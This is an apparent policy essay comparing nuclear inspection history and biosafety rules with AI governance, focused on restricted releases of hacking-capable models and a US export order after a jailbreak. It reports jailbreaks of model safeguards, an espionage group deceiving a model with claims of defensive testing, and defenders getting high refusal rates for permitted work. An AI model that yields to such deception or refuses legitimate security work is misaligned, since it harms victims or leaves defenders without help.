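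None of this would close the gap left by tying the rules to federal funding. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation. For now, an institution that receives federal life science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" it to make plans to stop that work. A company with no federal money doesn't have to report its work. A private backer could therefore pay for another horsepox project today without breaking the policy.

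### What carries over to AI

The 2026 policy leaves out most of what biologists do with AI. Researchers may design a new pathogen on a computer unless the work involves a country or organisation on a restricted list. The policy applies once they plan to make the pathogen. The White House will convene a group to monitor the field, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with a ban on funding. The policy protects much harmless research, but it relies on catching people when they move from the computer to the laboratory. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have argued in *Nature* that rules on dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends, should take account of AI.

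Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble the four levels from Asilomar. Both systems require stronger protection as the estimated danger rises. But biosafety levels are meant to contain organisms inside a building, whereas AI safety levels apply to products that a company may offer to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse them. A disabled bacterium also stays fairly harmless outside the laboratory, while anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

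Campaigners have instead concluded that scientists can stop when they need to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and cited gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had paused before. The leading companies did not pause. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, opposed the pause, arguing that only governments could realistically stop every team and that it would be a terrible idea for them to do so.

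In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg argued that scientists in public institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. He was not writing about AI, but companies already dominate that field, so his argument gives a reason to doubt that a halt like the one in 1974 would work there. No funder has as much power over these companies as NIH had over molecular biologists, and a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Because there are few leading developers, agreement is more plausible than Ng's reply suggests, but only until other groups catch up.

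These objections count less against Asilomar's advice on revising rules than against the halt, at least for models that a company can still change after release. A developer could follow that advice by funding research into which safeguards it can safely loosen.

The argument over lists also applies to AI safety frameworks, whose tracked categories are a list with the same weaknesses. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, and xAI's never included sexualised images. A developer could add a general duty to assess any serious misuse that its staff or outside researchers foresee. People would then argue over what counts as "serious", as they do over "substantial risk", so the developer would need someone independent to settle the disputes.

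Whichever rules officials choose, they have to find out what laboratories are doing. The American pathogen rules depend mainly on researchers describing their own plans truthfully. Under the 2026 policy, the new board may audit at most 25% of the declarations that a project raises no concern, so a false declaration has at least a 75% chance of escaping an audit each year. Most scientists have no reason to lie about their work, and the threat of losing funding will deter some of those who do, but a group that wants a weapon and has its own money will not file a declaration.

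## Nuclear inspections in Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Through the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the facilities Iraq had declared. The inspectors did what was required of them and found nothing wrong, because in practice they checked only what a country had declared.

That system was a fallback from the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Inspectors could then have treated any plant doing such work outside the monopoly as a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, worries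 about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Governments later agreed on a weaker system. In 1957 they founded the IAEA to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA safeguards. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its records with what they count and measure. If someone has diverted enough material for a bomb, the records and measurements should not match.

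### Iraq's clean inspections

IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south of Baghdad, about twice a year. They had access to two reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel workshop on a site with hundreds of buildings, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training transcript from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, much of it in buildings that Iraq had not declared.

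The IAEA inspected Iraq in early April 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. Hansard also records that on 27 November the IAEA announced that it had carried out another inspection and could account for all the material under safeguards. The announcement appears to have been correct.

By then, however, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel, according to exportcontrols.info. Inspectors learned the details only in 1995. They might eventually have caught this part of the programme through material accounting, because the fuel would have been missing. But they visited only twice a year, so Iraq could have had nearly six months before anyone noticed.

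In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Jacques Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames governments' shared assumption that countries would keep their promises under the treaty. He recalls that governments therefore saw the agency's job as checking declarations, and nobody had designed the inspections to catch a country that was trying to deceive the inspectors.

A clean inspection is reassuring only to the extent that it would have detected a secret programme. Suppose an analyst in 1990 put the chance of an Iraqi weapons programme at 20%. If the inspections had no chance of detecting one, a clean result should have left the estimate at 20%. With a 50% chance of detection, the estimate should have fallen to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%, and with a 90% chance, to about 2%. The accuracy of the measurements at the four declared locations hardly affects this calculation, because most of the programme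 was elsewhere.

### What inspectors found in 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and told the IAEA to inspect and remove or destroy it all. In principle, inspectors could go anywhere and see any document or person. In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, Baute calls these "dream conditions".

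Even so, the first team found little that May. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), Leslie Thorne, who led one of the later teams, describes stripped buildings, burned records and rubble scattered to hide what had been there. Iraq said a second site, Tarmiya, was a transformer factory, but inspectors noticed far more electrical equipment there than such a factory should have needed.

Intelligence from governments then helped the inspectors interpret what they had seen. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team left. Veterans of the American atomic bomb project studied the pictures of Tarmiya, and inspectors learned that the discs were magnets for enriching uranium by a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. The inspectors had arrived looking for centrifuges, a more modern method. Iraq did have a centrifuge programme,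 but their threat model was too narrow. Thorne advised others not to discount any possibility.

The second team searched for the magnets. Guards at one military camp refused to let the team in, and when they allowed it in three days later, the equipment was gone. The team arrived at another camp unannounced. While guards argued with the inspectors at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

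On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had also secretly made six grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It still denied the purpose of Al Atheer, its weapons development centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In September inspectors in Baghdad seized documents describing work on a weapon, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a car park for days to get the papers back. Before the war interrupted its programme, Iraq had expected to be producing large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

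### Looking for what a country has not declared

The discoveries greatly accelerated efforts to strengthen safeguards, according to Mayhew (2023). The IAEA already had more authority than it used. When governments negotiated the model safeguards agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a country reported. The agreement also let the agency ask for a "special inspection" at other places. But Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two minor uses of this power, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and concludes that the agency has in effect forfeited it. Officials avoid demanding special inspections because doing so amounts to a public accusation.

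Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

It also adopted new methods, including environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The composition of the particles can reveal undeclared enrichment even after the equipment is gone. Baute calls the technique one of the most effective in nuclear verification.

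Outside intelligence was essential in Iraq but unreliable. In February 1992 inspectors followed up an allegation of an underground reactor and found no evidence of one. Baute warns that defectors can embellish or invent stories, and that satellite images alone can't establish whether nuclear work is going on. By March 2003 inspectors had returned to Iraq and checked most of the concerns governments had raised. The IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though it wanted more time. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and nothing found afterwards contradicted the agency. Inspectors who can visit a site can therefore also help dismiss false alarms, if governments take their findings into account.

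The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, gave inspectors wider access and required countries to provide more information. It shifted the aim of inspections from accounting for declared material to finding anything undeclared. Baute believes inspectors with these powers would have stopped most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible because they already visited Tuwaitha, but someone would still have had to point them to Tarmiya.

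### What the Protocol has and has not found

The Protocol is voluntary. By 30 June 2025, 138 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to the IAEA (2025). Six months earlier, 47 countries had a safeguards agreement without the Protocol and four had neither, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most countries without the Protocol have little or no nuclear industry, but in the early 2020s they included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally but stopped in 2021, according to Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

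In the best-known cases since 1991, secret nuclear work came to light in different ways:

| Case | Did the Protocol apply? | How the work came to light |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | It did not exist yet | IAEA findings did not match the country's declaration |
| Iran, 2002 | No | An opposition group made it public |
| Libya, 2003 | No | Western intelligence followed its dealings with a smuggling network, and Libya then gave up the programme |
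| Iran, 2019–20 | Yes, provisionally | Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites |

Neither country exposed in 2002 and 2003 was applying the Protocol, so those cases don't count against it. They do suggest that a system without the Protocol still depends heavily on outsiders. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar dependence in biology, where defectors exposed the Soviet weapons programme because the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

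The particles in Iran are the clearest success in the table. The IAEA found them through the Protocol's expanded access and then spent years asking Iran to explain them. But a country can stop cooperating. In November 2025, after military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities that June, the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but still needed access to the damaged ones and to Iran's enriched uranium. By then the agency was struggling even to account for declared material, its older task.

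It is hard to say how many programmes the Protocol has prevented, because a government that was deterred has no reason to say so. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements. In 61 others, it vouched only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, which reprints the agency's announcement. The figures for 2022 were 74 of 134, so the share was about 55% in both years. The IAEA was not accusing those 61 countries of anything, but it was unusually honest for an inspectorate in publishing that its evaluation of them was unfinished.

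### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer's report that a model falls below every threshold in its tracked categories may be as accurate, and as limited, as the IAEA's statement about Iraq in November 1990. The developer also largely decides where examiners look, as Iraq did when it chose which buildings to declare.

Iraq hid its programme on purpose, though, while an AI developer may simply fail to foresee a misuse. Finding a misuse that the developer missed does not require inspections designed to defeat concealment.

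The larger difficulty with the comparison is that nuclear material is scarce and measurable. A bomb takes kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, and making them takes large plants that use a lot of electricity and leave particles behind. Finding out whether a country has left anything undeclared is therefore hard, but inspectors know what would count as an answer. Looking for serious AI misuse that nobody has listed is more open-ended. There is no amount of harmful help from AI so small that nobody could do damage with it, and no single test can check a chatbot for every kind of misuse. Monitoring for unusual patterns of use is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but it works only where a company can see the traffic.

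The comparison is weaker still because AI models can be copied. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all weapon-usable material from Iraq, and Iraq could not restore it from a duplicate. Nobody can remove every copy of an open-weight model from the world. The IAEA also deals with governments, whereas an individual who misuses a chatbot has signed no treaty and declared nothing. The agency can report a government's violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, though this did not stop North Korea, which the agency reported in 1993 and which tested a bomb in 2006.

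### What the review of nuclear analogies concludes

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of those also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions respond, private companies dominate the field, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Many of the works conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake.

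Hatz nonetheless considers the analogy useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between powerful states and cautionary examples of approaches that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took the Baruch Plan seriously. AI does not have to be much like uranium for the analogy to help in these ways. Hatz thinks researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

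This defence is reasonable, but if every mismatch counts as a lesson, hardly any comparison could fail. She also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which favours a positive verdict because a writer who found the analogy worthless would have had little to recommend. Her conclusion is best read as an account of what researchers get from the analogy, not as evidence that policies based on it would work.

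The most practical proposal in the review is to monitor advanced chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. One author, Baker, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for past nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in time. Others in the review note that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and that releasing a trained model's weights could undermine the controls. Counting chips could help inspectors find an undeclared training project, but it would help very little with detecting misuse. A fraudster with a subscription needs no chips of their own, and an inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its customers are asking for.

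Such controls also divide the world into those who have the technology and those who don't. Critics have long objected to this in the nuclear system, where the treaty lets only five of its members keep nuclear weapons. Hatz reports the same objection to leaving AI controls to a group of advanced states. People refused access to a company's most capable model could fairly raise it too.

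## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it judged the model too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. No rule required Anthropic to restrict the release, and according to a footnote in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

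### What testing had shown

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. They found that it could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's own developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The developers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the model.

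AISI tested the model independently on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that it later used on Kimi K3. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as it reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

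With only ten attempts each, the newer version's lead could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it probably is better. Neither simulation had active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

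Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of open-source software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The number of severe flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May, but Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of model use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

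If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have started much of this work with models already on sale, and attackers could have used the same models to look for flaws. The restriction mainly kept attackers from getting better help with exploitation. This fits Anthropic's own account. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names that ability as one of the company's primary reasons for the restricted release.

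### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work, on their own systems and on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits for using the model and gave another $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. It promised a public report within 90 days.

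In June, Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, all of which had to meet its security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In October, it began moving the organisations into a broader programme with published admission rules.

### Trusted access, step by step

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

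Anthropic next decides how far to loosen the safeguards. It offers three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
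| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The evidence requirements get stricter at each level. A testing company that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation, or proof that it has been in business for a year and employs certified testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. At all three levels, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

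Anthropic records members' activity to look for misuse. But an organisation with an existing exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can ask it not to store anything from internal work, which leaves less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These checks would have hindered GTG-1002, the espionage group that told Claude it was doing defensive tests. But an in-house or government red team only has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic does not check this with the systems' owners, so a dishonest employee of an approved organisation could still attack someone who had not agreed.

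### OpenAI's version

OpenAI restricts access in much the same way but admits more people. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August it divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red also covers some offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

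In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI still released the model, but blocked its most dangerous abilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users can have Astra review code for security but can't have it create exploits, and Daybreak members will eventually be able to do more.

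An outsider had to get access to Mythos Preview before they could try to misuse it. Anyone with a subscription can use Astra, so a jailbreak that got past its filters could give a stranger abilities that OpenAI considers critical. But the public release also lets programmers and scientists who have nothing to do with hacking use the model. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in June when it released Fable 5, a public model with stronger safeguards than its restricted twin, Mythos 5.

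The companies' frameworks also required different things. OpenAI's tests put Astra at a published level, while Anthropic acted outside its policy. But The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. Neither framework therefore settles who deserves access.

In an earlier case, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam. It published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risk, but they could not fix it in the meantime the way they could fix a software flaw.

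### Does the head start work?

The case for a restricted release rests on three premises:

1. Defenders can use a head start.
2. Repairs spread faster than the ability to attack does.
3. The company can keep access to the people it has checked.

There is good evidence for the first, at least for large companies. In a progress report of 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in the programme's success. Mozilla may have found more flaws partly because it searched harder, but it fixed them either way.

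Flaws take much longer to fix in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there. The November figures below come from that page, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
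| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two counts, but the number awaiting a patch tripled. In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3.2. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly 1,400 days to clear the backlog of 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. Many more reports will follow, because Anthropic's models had identified almost 38,000 possible flaws by November and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

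The situation is probably somewhat better than this. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms. Maintainers also fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic counted as severe, about 14%, but only about 2% of the others.

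Anthropic's progress report put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks. This presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would be the quickest ones. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic has helped mostly with model credits, which don't supply the missing people. It committed 25 times as much in credits as in cash. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes its next fund, which offers another $35 million in credits. Credits will help to the extent that models can write and test patches as well as find flaws.

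A patch protects people only after they install it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack in May 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England because they had not updated their computers. Publishing a patch can also increase the danger for those slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A model that is especially good at exploiting known flaws makes that delay more dangerous. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security organisations predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

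Meanwhile, other models were gaining similar abilities. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the early version of Mythos Preview, although GPT-5.5 had safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by only 4 to 7 months. Nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched only an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them.

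The second premise therefore looks roughly true of a browser that updates itself but false, so far, of most of the open-source flaws. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Later attackers can't use a severe flaw that someone has already fixed, and an immediate public release would have given attackers the model before any of these flaws were fixed.

### The users who got in

The third premise reportedly failed on the first day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg article, says that members of a private Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from what it knew of Anthropic's habits. The members reportedly did not use it for attacks. According to The Next Web,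 the group still had access when Bloomberg published its article on 21 April, two weeks after getting in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If, to use invented numbers, 2,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. With 200 people it would be about 18%. This is a good reason for the limits of 75 and 25 users at Anthropic's higher levels, and for expecting leaks as companies extend access to thousands.

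Lindner went further and assumed that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easy the break-in had been. The outsiders in this case could use the model on someone else's computers, and Anthropic could cut off that access. They did not get the model's weights, which nobody could have taken back. A restricted release can survive a few leaks of access if the company notices them quickly, but this one went unnoticed for two weeks.

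Anthropic has since tightened the rules. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. Shorter-lived keys should help against thieves like the hacktivist with the stolen keys, whom identity checks alone would not have stopped.

### Objections to the method

A private company is choosing who gets protection first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic partly conceded this objection at the launch by suggesting that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term. Its October rules are an improvement because they show applicants what evidence they need. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and the only options for an applicant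 it rejects are to reapply after seven days or go to a competitor.

Smaller firms and other countries have to wait. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States. Anthropic can argue that people everywhere use the partners' products, so a hospital in Kenya benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. Anthropic's account of the June expansion says a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and that reach is a sensible basis for deciding who gets access first. The benefit doesn't extend to custom software made for a hospital or a small bank, because no partner will search it. Such organisations can now apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days, but they need someone who knows what to do with the results. Even approved users may be refused help with permitted work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*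 (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether a withheld model is as dangerous as its developer claims. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though his company, OpenAI, is Anthropic's main competitor and was restricting its own cyber models. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. VulnCheck, a security company, searched the public records and at first found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which was explicitly credited to Glasswing.

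Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret. As a partial solution, it publishes a hash for each flaw, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the written details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Its dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. After five months, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and that the data had many discrepancies. A hash also cannot show that a flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it. AISI's tests are better evidence of the danger because AISI ran them itself. A company that withholds a model could routinely have such a body test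 it early as part of the decision.

The method suits cybersecurity better than other kinds of misuse. A model that can find a flaw also helps the owner repair it, and the repair can reach millions of computers in days. Biology has some cases like this, such as the flaw in DNA screening software that the software's makers fixed before the Microsoft-led team published. But a few months' head start would protect few people from a new virus, because vaccines take much longer than software updates. Trusted access in biology is more useful for letting vaccine researchers past filters that stop everyone else, and it could last as long as the filters do. A company would have little persuasive ability left to withhold, because models that out-argued elite debaters were already on sale.

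## The US order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, two months after Anthropic chose on its own to withhold Mythos Preview, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier. It couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone until July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

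### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let officials vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

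Testing of Fable 5's safeguards began before the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

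Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

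Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

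### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give his reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were more specific with Anthropic, insisting that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed White House official says that the administration checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

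Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks based this on conversations with people inside and outside government, according to his post in Tom's Hardware. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details. Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it didn't until the letter came.

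According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

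Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). They said Mythos was good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

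Anthropic's comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing that would be new to attackers. They are weaker evidence of the technique's limits, because a more ambitious user might have got more out of it. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it was judging its own product. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

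A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards to get past. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order included Mythos and focused on foreigners. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said that officials had not raised it when discussing the jailbreak and the order.

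### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington on 15 June to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and lifted the restriction on Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He removed the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

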